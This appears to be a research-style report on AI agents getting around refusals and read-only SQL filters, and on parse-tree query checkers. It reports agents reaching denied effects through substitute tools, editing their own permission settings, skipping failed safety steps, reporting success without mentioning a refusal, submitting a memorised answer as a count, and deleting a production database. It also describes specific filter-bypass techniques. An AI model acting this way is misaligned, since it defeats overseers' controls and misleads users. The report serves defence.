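In the abstract of a German conference talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand (2026) reports that he examined 19 supposedly read-only SQL servers and found vulnerabilities in 18, spending no more than 30 minutes on each. He gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that a visitor could use to change product prices or other users' passwords.

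Hildebrand had published a series on such servers in July, two months before the talk. Vivek (2026) reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that Hildebrand found read-only bypasses in 14 servers, including the official one for the database MariaDB. The higher number in September probably means that Hildebrand kept testing. According to Vivek, the bypasses had three causes: incomplete denylists, validation that missed a further statement, and tools that pasted their arguments into SQL. The first two match the AWS and ProxySQL cases, and the third matches the Doris server, where an attacker could add SQL through the database-name field. In at least one case, Hildebrand could combine bypasses to run code on the PostgreSQL machine. Vivek, who sells a competing way to query databases, dates Datadog's study eight months too late, so the details in this summary need some caution.

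The result of 18 out of 19 is striking, but it covers only the servers Hildebrand picked. If he chose ones that looked weak, the share among all read-only servers is lower. A server that lets a visitor delete every table also counts the same as one with a minor flaw. The time limit is more informative than the count, because if a specialist needs at most half an hour per server, these gaps are not obscure and a determined attacker should expect to find one.

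Akamai's researchers used an automated, AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and reported vulnerabilities in three projects, or about 1%. This figure and the 95% measure different things, because most MCP servers don't promise read-only SQL and Akamai also looked at authentication and other matters. Akamai may have found more than these three, since it describes them as representative of a broader problem. Neither percentage is the chance that a particular read-only tool will fail.

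The advisories provide good evidence about what causes these failures. Small projects and large companies independently made the same few mistakes in servers for several databases. In most cases the researcher had a working demonstration, so there is little doubt that the mechanism failed. An owner assessing a new tool can check for the same causes: whether the tool accepts several statements at once, whether a query can end the transaction around it, and which functions a read query can call.

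### Known attacks

None of these advisories reports that anyone used the flaw outside a test. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that the first flaw involving MCP was added on 2 September 2026. That flaw was in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, and concerned authentication, not a read-only filter. Because it was the first, none of the flaws in the Anthropic, ExecuteAutomation, ProxySQL and Pinot servers had entered the catalogue before then, although all were already public.

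Attackers have done damage through an MCP server in at least one other case. Marc David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, describes how someone found a flaw in a server run by the German web host Mittwald, read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 of their projects. A session token stands in for a customer's login, so an attacker who has one can often do whatever the customer could, without having to get past a query filter.

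The lack of reported attacks on read-only filters is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a bypass reaches the database as an ordinary query from an account that is allowed to connect. In ProxySQL's case, the tool reported only a successful read. Many owners would not notice a bypass unless something important disappeared.

The advisories also don't describe an agent finding a gap by itself. In Datadog's example, a user dictates the harmful query and asks the chatbot to run it unchanged. Tal and Sawicki sent their queries to the tools without going through a model, and AWS assumes that an outsider has written the SQL. These cases apply directly to an attacker who steers an agent, but much less to an agent that merely wants to finish its task. PostgreSQL's error message would help such an agent, though, because it gives the read-only transaction as the reason for refusing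 a write. A model that knows SQL also knows how to end a transaction, so the outcome may depend on whether it treats the message as a limit or as a fault to work around.

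## Experiments and incidents: what agents do after a refusal

After a refusal, an agent can stop and tell the user, or it can look for another way to get the same result. The surveys and advisories show that another way usually exists, but they describe workarounds found by researchers or by models that researchers had told to look for them. Measuring how often agents look for workarounds on their own requires experiments that give them an ordinary task, refuse part of it and observe what they do.

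Lian and colleagues published the most direct experiment of this kind in November 2026. They wrote 43 scenarios in which a user makes a request and the agent's first tool call fails. The requests include exporting all customer records, copying a production database into a development environment and switching off a user's multi-factor authentication. In each scenario, a second tool can produce the same effect, and a script checks whether the agent calls that tool with arguments that would produce it. The tools are simulated, so the experiment treats such a call as having produced the effect.

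The researchers varied the reason for the failure and what the agent could see afterwards. The host's policy denied the call, the tool had a technical fault, or the message gave no reason. Afterwards, the second tool was missing, available with nothing pointing to it, or suggested in a message. The researchers tested nine models, with five trials of nearly every combination, for 23,056 runs in all.

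### With no advice to follow

In the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests, when the second tool was available but nothing pointed to it, the models used it to achieve the denied effect in 3% to 30% of runs. After a technical fault, when switching tools is the right thing to do, the models switched in 17% to 67% of runs. Every model switched less often after a denial than after a fault, so the stated reason affects how often they switch.

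When the message gave no reason, each model behaved much as it did after a fault. Agents seem to keep trying by default and to hold back only when a message explicitly says the request is denied. A tool that answers a forbidden query with only "query failed" will therefore probably lead to more attempts than one that names the policy.

Even the lowest rate matters over time. If the shop's agent met a hundred refusals a month and always had a tool the filter didn't cover, it would get around about three of them at a rate of 3% and thirty at 30%. These rates are for short sessions, in which the agent could take at most six more steps after the failure.

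What developers reward may partly explain this behavior. Lian and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests recovery from tool failures, including access errors. When the original path stays blocked, the benchmark counts switching to an equivalent tool as the correct answer. This scoring is sensible if the access error is a fault, but it rewards a bypass if the error enforces a policy.

### One sentence of advice

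Error messages often tell the agent what to do next, for example to use another tool if the first is unavailable. Such a recovery hint helps when a tool is broken. Lian and colleagues added one neutral sentence of this kind to the failure message and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the share of runs in which each model went on to use the second tool:

| Model | Denial, no hint | Denial with hint | Fault, no hint | Fault with hint |
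|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29% | 100% | 38% | 99% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 30% | 88% | 67% | 95% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| gpt-5-nano | 15% | 77% | 65% | 97% |
| gpt-6-luna | 19% | 75% | 53% | 94% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3% | 72% | 17% | 95% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4% | 46% | 21% | 84% |
| kimi-k3 | 18% | 17% | 55% | 62% |
| deepseek-flash | 6% | 3% | 27% | 43% |

With the hint, seven of the nine models achieved the denied effect in 46% to 100% of runs, although the message with the hint also stated that the host's policy had denied the call. The other two hardly reacted to the hint after a denial, but they also recovered less often after a fault, so no model combined a low bypass rate with a high recovery rate.

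The effect persists without persuasive wording. When the researchers mentioned a related tool without suggesting that the agent use it, gpt-6-luna still reached the denied effect in 76% of runs and gpt-4o-mini in 59%. With the hint, the bypass rate across all nine models was similar for high-risk actions (62%) and medium-risk ones (60%). In eight further scenarios, the request itself was improper, such as a user asking to delete their own access log, and the six OpenAI models still complied in 40% to 80% of runs.

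Newer models were not reliably better. Kimi-k3 did far better than its predecessor kimi-k2.6, but gpt-6-luna, the newest of the OpenAI models, did worse than gpt-5.6-luna.

Hints of this kind are common in real tools. Lian and colleagues read the error messages of the 99 most downloaded MCP servers on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. At least 26 of the servers return failure messages with recovery hints, and in three of those, a refusal or access error suggests another route. The survey of Gemini CLI files found that people who write policies add such advice too.

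The percentages are not a reliable guide to how often agents would bypass a filter on SQL. All nine models are low-cost, and three of them, including gpt-6-luna, ran with reasoning switched off. A stronger model might comply with a denial more often, or it might be better at finding alternatives. Each scenario also offered only one alternative, which always worked, so the agents never had to search. An agent that faces a text filter may have to try several queries before one gets through, though it also has many more to choose from. The comparison between runs with and without a hint is more reliable because only the hint differed. Its result held up reasonably well when four of the models planned every step themselves instead of continuing from a prepared conversation. In those runs, their bypass rates with the hint were 91%, 77%, 55% and 13%.

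### Rules for a tool and rules for an effect

Lian and colleagues repeated the test on real software. They connected the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, to the official MCP server for files. A user asked the agent to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collected every night, which the host's policy forbade. The researchers then checked the disk to see whether the list had arrived.

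They enforced the policy in two ways. A tool-scoped rule refuses a particular tool or command, here moving a file into the vendor's folder. An effect-scoped rule refuses every known way to produce an effect, here every tool on the server that can write into that folder. Three models each ran ten times per condition.

Under the tool-scoped rule, gpt-4o-mini tried to move the file and was refused every time. Without a hint, it stopped in all ten runs and told the user about the policy. With a hint that suggested writing a new file, it delivered the list in nine of ten runs, each time by copying the file instead of using the suggested tool. Neither the hint nor the rule had mentioned copying, so the model apparently took the hint to mean that the goal was still within reach. All nine final messages reported success without mentioning the refusal, so the user would have had no reason to check.

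The other two models often never encountered the refusal. gpt-5.4-nano copied the file straight away in 15 of its 20 runs, and gpt-6-luna did so in six. The rule didn't cover copying, so all 21 copies reached the vendor's folder. In the nine runs where these models encountered the refusal, they never delivered the file. In another ten runs, gpt-6-luna read a note in the folder about the vendor's nightly collection and declined to proceed before trying to write anything.

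Altogether, the list reached the vendor in 30 of the 60 runs under the tool-scoped rule. In 21 of those 30, the agent had never received a refusal, which is the same kind of failure as the shop's call to `close_year`. An owner who searches the logs for refusals followed by a success would find only the other nine.

Under the effect-scoped rule, no file reached the vendor's folder in any of the 60 runs, but the agents kept trying. After a refusal with a hint, gpt-4o-mini tried to copy the file in all ten runs. The other two models tried a direct copy in 12 and 8 of their 20 runs. The rule did not measurably interfere with honest work, since the agents still completed the task in seven to ten of every ten runs when the failure was only a storage fault.

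The zero result depended on the researchers listing every tool on the server that could write to the folder. That is feasible for a file server with few tools, but a tool that accepts any SQL query is much harder to cover. A ban on the word "delete" is a tool-scoped rule, and even a rule intended to be effect-scoped covers only the routes its author knows about. The test didn't measure how such a rule would perform if its list had a gap, but the repeated attempts suggest that some agents would find the gap.

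### Defences and what they cost

A host could stop every bypass by never letting an agent switch tools after a failure, but the agent would then fail whenever a tool had a temporary fault. Lian and colleagues therefore measured, for each defence, how often agents got around a high-risk denial and how often they recovered from a fault. These tests covered four of the nine models in 11,352 further runs, all with a hint in the original failure message.

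| Defence | High-risk bypasses | Recovery after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove hints from all failures | 18% | 34% |
| Remove hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Instruction not to reach a denied result another way | 39% | 71% |
| The same instruction, with permission to recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
| Denial in a structured form that states its scope | 44% | 77% |
| A second model reviews each call | 7% | 9% |
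| Memory of denied effects | 0% | 81% |
| Memory, with hints removed from denials | 0% | 82% |

Removing the hint from denials takes little work and prevents most bypasses with almost no loss of recovery. The host can do this reliably for refusals it issues itself, because it can distinguish its own denials from faults. It can't do so when a tool or the database behind it refuses, so the people who write the tool's messages have to leave the hint out.

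Instructing the agent worked less well. One version of the denial message prohibited the effect through any tool for the rest of the session, and the system prompt explained that suggestions were only for technical failures. GPT-4o-mini still got around about 96% of high-risk denials, the same share as with no defence.

The reviewing model stopped most bypasses, but it also stopped most legitimate recoveries. It refused 90% of the time when the earlier failure was a denial and 88% when it was a fault, so it barely distinguished between the two. The reviewer was gpt-4o-mini, the model most easily influenced by hints, and a stronger model might do much better.

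With the memory, the host records each effect it has denied and refuses every later call that would produce it. This meets Lian and colleagues' standard that a denial should apply to the effect, not only to the refused call. The zero rate of denied effects therefore follows from the design. The experiment measures how often the memory causes wrong refusals after a fault, which never happened in 516 runs, and how often agents keep trying after a denial. With the memory alone, the host refused a later call in 61% of the denial runs, compared with 15% when it also removed the hints.

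The memory recognised each denied effect using a test the researchers had written for that scenario. A real host has to recognise denied effects itself. If the shop's host denies a deletion from `orders` and the agent then calls `close_year`, the memory helps only if the host can detect that the procedure deletes orders.

### When a fault leads around a safeguard

In many cases an agent oversteps its task while recovering from an ordinary fault, without having been refused anything. *Recovery Gone Too Far* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Lian and colleagues summarise, studied agents that respond to a fault such as a rate limit by calling a substitute tool that may do more than the original. For example, a forced upload to a shared code repository can erase a colleague's work. Agents crossed the boundary of their task in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios. Whether a substitute was harmful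 depended on the state of its target, which the agent had to work out for itself, so these rates show poor judgement about side effects more than disregard for a rule. Wang and colleagues propose a monitor that withholds the substitute call once.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which an agent must first complete a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or validating access before querying a database. They made that step fail and checked whether the agent continued without it. An attacker could also cause the same failure by using up a quota that several applications share, without sending the agent an instruction.

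The first experiment covered seven models and 756 runs. When the fault hit the protective step, the agent went on to lose a protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally (16%), compared with nine of 247 (4%) when the fault hit at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so checking only the result would not have revealed the problem. A further study tested whether clearer information helps. In 68 runs, the agents kept planning unprotected steps after genuine feedback that the protection had failed.

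This result affects where a filter should sit. If the shop's query checker is a separate tool that the agent is supposed to call before `execute_sql`, the agent can skip it when it times out. Building the check into `execute_sql`, and refusing queries when the check does not complete, prevents this. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tested a version of this built-in enforcement that checks the required protections again immediately before each sensitive action. They observed 97 violations in the 288 runs without it and none in the 576 runs with it.

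### Restrictions without an explanation

An agent can try to get around a text filter by rewording its query or command. The operating system can restrict an agent without matching any text, for example by making folders read-only for the account the agent runs under. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents cope with such restrictions. Its test, Boundary-Bench, covered twelve pairs of a model and a host program on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system-administration problems. It ran each task three times without restrictions and three times under each of two policies. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so this evidence doesn't come only from low-cost models.

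The strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and let the agent reach only 205 internet domains. Nobody told the agents about the policy. When they hit a limit, they saw an ordinary system error, such as a message that a file system was read-only.

Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more under this policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something that the policy forbade. On the other 82 tasks, success across all the pairs fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

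Agents almost never gave up early. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked requests.

Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks to see what the extra money was spent on. The median cost had roughly tripled on both tasks, and they attribute 97% of the increase to building workarounds. For example, when the agent was blocked from installing a set of tools, it would compile them from source instead. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it still fell from 90% to 29%.

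Most of these workarounds are not bypasses. In one task, the agents needed an R package, and the usual download sites were off limits. They tried one site after another until they found the package in a repository that the policy allowed, so they reached their goal without producing a blocked effect. Most owners would be glad of this kind of persistence. In the scenarios of Lian and colleagues, by contrast, the second tool always produced the exact effect that the host had just denied. If the shop's agent were refused a deletion, it could ask a manager to approve it without breaking the rules, but calling `close_year` would break them.

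An agent can't always tell from an error message why something was blocked. If the owner had blocked the download sites only because they were slow, the owner would welcome a download from another source. If the owner wanted no new software on the machine, the same download would defeat the purpose of the block, and the fault would lie partly with a policy that still allowed it. The agents in Boundary-Bench had no explanation for the block, so their persistence doesn't show that they would disregard a stated rule.

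One of the seven impossible tasks asked for a count of tokens in an online dataset that the agents couldn't reach. In 13 runs the agent submitted the expected number and passed, because the test checked only the answer. In the run that Davidovich and colleagues examine in detail, the agent never obtained the data, and they suspect that the model had memorised the number. This is worse than a workaround because, although the agent broke no restriction, a user would have received a number that looked like the result of a count the agent had not done.

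Boundary-Bench measures the overhead that restrictions add and makes no claim about how secure they are. The benchmark probed each restriction before every run, including with attempts to get around it, and discarded the run if a probe failed. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a determined agent could escape the operating system's limits, but they show that capable agents will spend a lot of time and money looking for another route.

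### Agents that change their own limits

Some agents can edit the settings that restrict them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) began with an incident on an agent platform called Dispach. A user asked for a new file in the home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file.

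To measure how often an agent loosens a protected setting, Hossain and Mahmud wrote six requests that didn't name the setting but were easiest to fulfil by loosening it. In one, the owner wants to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Six more requests named the change outright. Every request gave the agent general permission to change its settings. With no defence, gpt-5.6-luna loosened a protected setting in 25 of 72 runs, including eight of the 36 where the user hadn't named it. Hossain and Mahmud treat these cases as compliance because the agent did what the user literally asked.

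They then compared two defences. The first was a written prohibition in the agent's instructions:

| Defence | Saved when the request named the setting | Saved when the request described only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prohibition that names the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prohibition that describes the effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prohibition worked only on requests that used its own vocabulary. Text filters fail in a similar way, though here a language model was interpreting the rule. Combining the two prohibitions reduced the saved changes to four of 36, compared with 12 of 36 with no prohibition in the same series of runs. An owner who tests a prohibition only with requests that repeat its words will greatly overestimate how well it works.

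The second defence was a check inside the configuration tool that refuses changes to six protected settings. Across gpt-5.6-luna and a small model, llama3.2:3b, the agents attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 runs and saved none. Because the agents attempted these changes, the result is evidence about the check. In an unrelated test of another safeguard on the same platform, Hossain and Mahmud also recorded no harmful actions, but the models had never tried any, so the test could not show whether the safeguard worked. A text filter's clean record is likewise uninformative if the agents never tried anything it should block.

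In some runs, the user tried to get past the check by answering the agent's first reply with a complaint that the refusal was unacceptable and a demand for the same result through whatever settings the agent could change. The agent sometimes attempted a protected change again, and the check blocked it. In other runs, the agent found a permitted substitute. For example, it responded to the wifi request by enabling access from the same machine only and explaining the limit to the user.

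This check compares names, much as a text filter does, but it held because the configuration tool allows few ways to phrase a change, and the check covers them. The tool can only change settings, each setting has a known place in one file, and the tool rejects any setting that a developer hasn't listed as changeable. SQL offers far more ways to phrase a change.

An agent with a shell can also bypass the check by editing the configuration file directly, and enabling a shell is one of the changes the tool permits. Hossain and Mahmud say that an owner who relies on the check must not give the agent a shell. The evidence is also limited, because most of it comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the 36 runs of each type repeat only six requests. Hossain and Mahmud call gpt-5.6-luna a frontier model, while Lian and colleagues count it among their low-cost ones. A small trial with two newer Claude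 models gave similar results, with 15 attempts in 24 runs with the check and no protected change saved.

### The PocketOS deletion

Experiments can measure how often agents look for another route, but they use invented records. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of a real company, PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and all of its volume-level backups in nine seconds with a single call to the hosting company Railway.

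*AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, Euronews, 28 April 2026) reported that the agent was doing a routine task when it wiped the data to "fix" a problem, without anyone's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware).

The agent deleted the data without getting around a refusal. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), it used a long-lived, account-wide access token that it had found on a developer's machine. When a person deleted a volume (a unit of storage) through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours so that the deletion could be undone. Deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Tom's Hardware writes that the agent "bypassed" the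 delay, but the delay had never applied to deletions through that interface.

The gap had already affected another customer, who asked Railway in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* to recover a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. Railway has since extended the window to both routes. In the terms of the file-server experiment, the safeguard now covers the effect, which is the deletion of a volume, rather than one tool that can cause it.

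When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote what Crane calls a written confession, listing the safety rules it had violated. That text is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation after the fact whatever the cause. But it illustrates a distinction that *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, makes between the limit a person stated and the one the code enforced. Railway's software would have carried out the same call from anyone who held the token.

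A filter on SQL could not have prevented this deletion, because the agent removed the storage beneath the database without sending a query. Denying the agent's database role the right to delete rows would not have helped either. A token limited to the agent's task could have stopped the call, and delaying deletions on every route would have made this one reversible. In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed cases in which their own agents exceeded the limits of a test or task.

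## Checks that parse the query

Many of the failures described so far come from matching characters. For example, a filter blocks a harmless search because it contains the word "delete", or checks only the first word and misses a second statement. A checker avoids such errors if it parses the query into its grammatical structure, much as the database does, and applies its rules to that structure.

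### From characters to a tree

Take the shop's search for the customer who wanted an old address deleted:

```
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE notes LIKE '%delete%'
```

A scanner splits this text into tokens and labels them. `SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE` and `LIKE` are keywords, `id`, `orders` and `notes` are names, and everything between the quotation marks is a single string. The scanner discards spaces, line breaks and comments. The parser then fits the tokens to the grammar and builds the parse tree:

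```
read (SELECT)
├─ result: column id
├─ source: table orders
└─ condition: LIKE
   ├─ column notes
   └─ string '%delete%'
```

Each line is a node. The checker walks the tree, comparing every node with a policy. Suppose the shop's policy allows one statement per request, which must be a read. The statement may use the tables `orders` and `customers` and the functions `count`, `sum` and `lower`, and the checker refuses everything else. The search passes because it is a single read of a listed table and calls no functions.

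The word "delete" no longer causes a false alarm when the parser treats it as part of a string. Comments and odd spacing can't hide a deletion, because the scanner removes them before the checker applies any rule. If a request contains several statements, the parser returns several trees, so the checker can detect this by counting them.

But a check has to look below the top of the tree. PostgreSQL lets a read include a named subquery that deletes rows and passes them to the outer statement, so the top node is a read and the deletion is further down. A small project described on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, walks the whole tree for this reason and finds the deletion however deeply it is nested.

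The shop's policy also stops the call to `close_year`, because a procedure call is not a read. If the developer had written `close_year` as a function, which a read can call, the walk would refuse the query because the function's name isn't on the list, even if the function were harmless.

SqlAugur, an MCP server for Microsoft's SQL Server database, publishes a policy of this kind on its NuGet package page, *SqlAugur 1.6.1*. It accepts a single `SELECT` statement and refuses any that would create a table, read from outside sources or reach linked servers. It also offers some diagnostic stored procedures, which it accepts by name, but it blocks the parameters that would make them write their results to a table. It allows queries across several databases on the same server, and owners who don't want this can limit the login's permissions, according to the page.

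The policy permits reads regardless of how much they disclose. By default, SqlAugur returns at most 1,000 rows per query and runs at most 60 queries a minute. These limits protect the server from an agent stuck in a loop, but they let an agent collect up to 60,000 rows a minute.

### Injection as a change of structure

Researchers developed parse-tree checks for websites. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, Su and Wassermann (2006) gave what they call the first formal definition of SQL injection. They treat a web application as a function that joins fixed strings and visitors' inputs into a query. The query is an attack if it parses and at least one input does not match exactly the text beneath some node of a permitted type in the parse tree.

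Suppose the shop's website asks for an order number and inserts it into a query. If a visitor types only a number, the input becomes one node in the parse tree. If an attacker adds a condition after the number, the input spreads over several branches, and no single node covers it exactly. The definition depends on the whole query because the same words can be a command in one place and quoted text in another.

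Su and Wassermann turned the definition into a program called SqlCheck, one of the three tools that Halfond and colleagues rated as fully handling alternate encodings. SqlCheck works in four steps:

1. The application puts a pair of markers around each input, and the markers stay with the input as the program builds the query.
2. SqlCheck parses the marked query with a modified grammar, in which a pair of markers may enclose only a permitted unit.
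3. If the query doesn't parse, SqlCheck blocks it.
4. If it does parse, SqlCheck removes the markers and sends the query to the database.

They proved that this procedure accepts a query if and only if the query is grammatical and not an attack by their definition. They then tested SqlCheck on five web applications, each in two programming languages. It stopped all 36,848 attempted attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query.

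The perfect score was expected from the proof, so the test mainly confirmed that the program contained no serious mistakes. Another research group had compiled the attacks from public sources, so none had been written to defeat SqlCheck. Su and Wassermann acknowledge that an attacker could get past their version by guessing the markers, which were random four-letter strings, and they describe a fix.

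The definition also assumes that the fixed part of a query expresses what the programmer intended, which is a more important limit for agents. If a programmer mistakenly writes a query that drops a needed table, the definition doesn't count it as an attack. An agent with `execute_sql` supplies the whole query, so there is no fixed part. A policy that permits any complete statement would allow everything the agent writes, including deletions, and a policy that permits only values would block every query.

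The shop's allowlist falls between these extremes by permitting complete statements of certain types. SqlCheck could infer the intended structure from the developer's code, but for an agent's queries somebody has to list the intended statements, tables and functions, and the check is limited by how well that list captures the intention.

### Checking inside the database

Su and Wassermann advised against building their check into the database's own parser because developers often move an application to a different database product and could lose the protection without noticing.

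About a dozen years later, in *SEPTIC*, Medeiros, Beatriz and colleagues put a check inside the database. They argue that defences outside it rely on assumptions about how it processes a query, and that some are wrong, such as the belief that escaping functions catch every dangerous character. Only the database has unambiguous information about what it will treat as a command.

SEPTIC is a module for the MySQL database that examines each query after MySQL parses and validates it but before running it. During a training period without attacks, SEPTIC records the structure of every query the application sends, leaving the values blank. It then compares each new query with the recorded structure, checking first the number of nodes and then their types.

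A third comparison is between the parsed query and the original text. Suppose administrators log in through a query with one condition and ordinary users through a query with two. An attacker might use a comment to cut the users' query short, so that its structure matches the administrators' query. SEPTIC detects this because the original text contains words that are missing from the parsed query.

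In Medeiros and colleagues' tests with several applications, SEPTIC missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, while the alternatives they tried, including the ModSecurity firewall, made errors. SEPTIC slowed MySQL by about 2.2%.

These results don't transfer easily to agents. The tested applications sent a limited set of queries that developers had written, so a training period could cover most of them. An agent writes queries with new structures whenever people ask new questions. SEPTIC quarantines unfamiliar structures until an administrator classifies them, so the shop's administrator would have a lot of work and its staff would face long waits. The objection about moving to another database is weaker for an agent's tool, because the tool usually connects to a known product.

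### A position that the checker skipped

Postgres MCP Pro is an MCP server whose restricted mode checks each query's parse tree against an allowlist. In September 2026 it became the main public example of such a check failing. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*, which credits George Chen with the discovery, explains that the server did not check function names in the `FROM` clause. This clause normally names tables, but PostgreSQL also accepts functions there and represents them with a separate type of node. An attacker could therefore call functions that read files on the database's machine, which restricted mode was supposed to prevent.

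VulnCheck scores the flaw 9.2 out of 10, with serious harm to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability. A read-only transaction doesn't prevent this, because reading a file doesn't change the database. The database role matters because PostgreSQL normally reserves these functions for superusers and roles with a specific permission.

OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) lists every version up to 0.3.0 as affected. On 2 December, three months after publication, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version and no evidence of exploitation. OffSeq warns that a lack of such evidence doesn't prove safety.

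The parsed tree contained the function's name in a clearly labelled place, but the checker did not check that part of the tree. This kind of gap is easier to prevent than a gap in a text denylist, because the grammar has a finite number of places where a function name can appear, while there are infinitely many ways to write a query. A developer can go through those places and write a test for each, but has to repeat this when a new version of the database extends the grammar.

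A checker's safety also depends on how it treats node types its author forgot. If it only looks for bad nodes, it accepts every type that nobody wrote a rule for. If it refuses by default, a forgotten type blocks some legitimate queries until a user complains, but no new operation gets through. The small project in Glama's directory follows the principle that "Unfamiliar is not the same as safe" and refuses any type of statement it has no rule for.

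Refusing unknown node types would not by itself have prevented the Postgres MCP Pro flaw, because the node type involved was on the server's accepted list. The server accepted the node without checking the function inside it. A safer rule is to accept a node only after checking each of its parts, and to check function names the same way wherever the grammar allows a function.

A filter can also check a parsed query against a denylist. Spectral Core's *Dangerous-function denial* describes a commercial product that blocks listed functions even when they are nested inside a query that looks like a read. Spectral Core says that the list must keep up with the extensions installed in the database. Parsing lets the product find listed functions reliably, but the check would still allow a dangerous function that is missing from the list.

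Another developer has since turned a copy of Postgres MCP Pro into a separate project with a policy that refuses by default. Its description on Glama says only that the policy stops "the ordinary, unmalicious version" of each failure, and that it does not replace PostgreSQL's roles. The project also returns errors that an agent can "read and act on", but these should not suggest another way to get a blocked result, because hints strongly affected the agents tested by Lian and colleagues.

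### When two parsers disagree

If a checker outside the database has its own parser, it can parse a query differently than the database does and approve something other than what the database runs.

Some mismatches are harmless if the checker refuses whatever it can't parse. The firewalls that Claroty tested in 2022 let an attack through when they didn't recognise the JSON syntax in it. A strict checker would have blocked the attack, along with legitimate queries that used the same syntax, so users would have noticed the problem long before ten years had passed.

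The dangerous mismatches occur when the checker and the database both accept a query but parse it differently. If they disagree about where a string or comment ends, the checker may treat some words as quoted text while the database treats them as a command. The checker's parse tree then looks harmless, and even a complete allowlist will approve it. Parsers that cover many dialects are particularly at risk, because each dialect has its own rules for quotation marks, comments and special characters.

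The usual remedy is to use the database's own parser. SqlAugur uses the parser that Microsoft publishes for its SQL dialect, and the successor to Postgres MCP Pro uses pglast, a library built on PostgreSQL's parser. The parser's version and settings must also match the database's. MySQL, for example, has a setting that determines whether double quotation marks enclose a string or a name, so a checker that assumes the wrong setting can misread a query even if its grammar is correct.

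Some rules don't require the checker to parse the query. One server listed on Glama sends every query through PostgreSQL's extended query protocol, which allows only one statement per request, as do the prepared statements in the repaired reference server. PostgreSQL counts the statements itself, so this limit can't fail because the checker and the database parse the query differently.

A check that parses a query needs to interpret the text as the next program to read it will, and that program may not be the database. pgAdmin 4, a tool for managing PostgreSQL databases, passes some export requests to the command-line program psql. In October 2026 its developers fixed a critical flaw that let a logged-in user with permission to export data run operating-system commands on pgAdmin's machine. The Japanese news site Security NEXT attributes the flaw to a difference between how pgAdmin's validation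 and psql interpreted the same input (*DB管理ツール「pgAdmin 4」に複数脆弱性*, 2026). An earlier fix to the same feature had been insufficient. Even a perfect SQL parser might not have prevented the flaw, because psql also accepts commands that aren't part of SQL.

### What the tree leaves out

Even with the right parser and complete coverage, a checker examines only what the agent wrote. The database may run much more than that, as it does when the agent calls `close_year`.

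Another example is a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when somebody changes a table. Suppose the shop lets its agent record returned goods by adding rows to a table named `returns`, and a developer has attached a trigger to this table that deletes an order from `orders` once the customer has sent everything back. The parse tree of the agent's query contains only an insertion into `returns`. It doesn't contain the name `orders`, a deletion, or even a procedure call that a cautious checker could refuse.

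Ordinary triggers respond to changes, so a read-only policy mostly avoids them, but views affect reads too. The shop might add a view named `open_orders` to the list of permitted tables because its name sounds harmless. If the view also draws on a table of customers' addresses, the agent can read those addresses even though that table isn't on the list, because the parse tree contains only the view's name.

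The functions on the allowlist need review for the same reason procedures do. Built-in functions such as `count` need it less often than the shop's own, because they change only when somebody upgrades the database.

Dynamic SQL is a problem only when code that the policy permits assembles it. An agent that tries to assemble and run SQL directly normally needs a type of statement that the shop's policy refuses. But a permitted function assembles its SQL inside the database after the check, so the checker can't refuse the resulting statement. A module in SEPTIC's position could in principle examine that statement when the database parses it, but it would then need a policy for every statement that the shop's own code legitimately runs, including the yearly deletion in `close_year`.

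For a tool that only reads, the shop can keep these gaps small by allowing only a few tables and built-in functions, and none of its own views or functions. The more of its own views and functions it lets the agent use, the more the check's safety depends on people reviewing their code.

### Letting the agent supply only values

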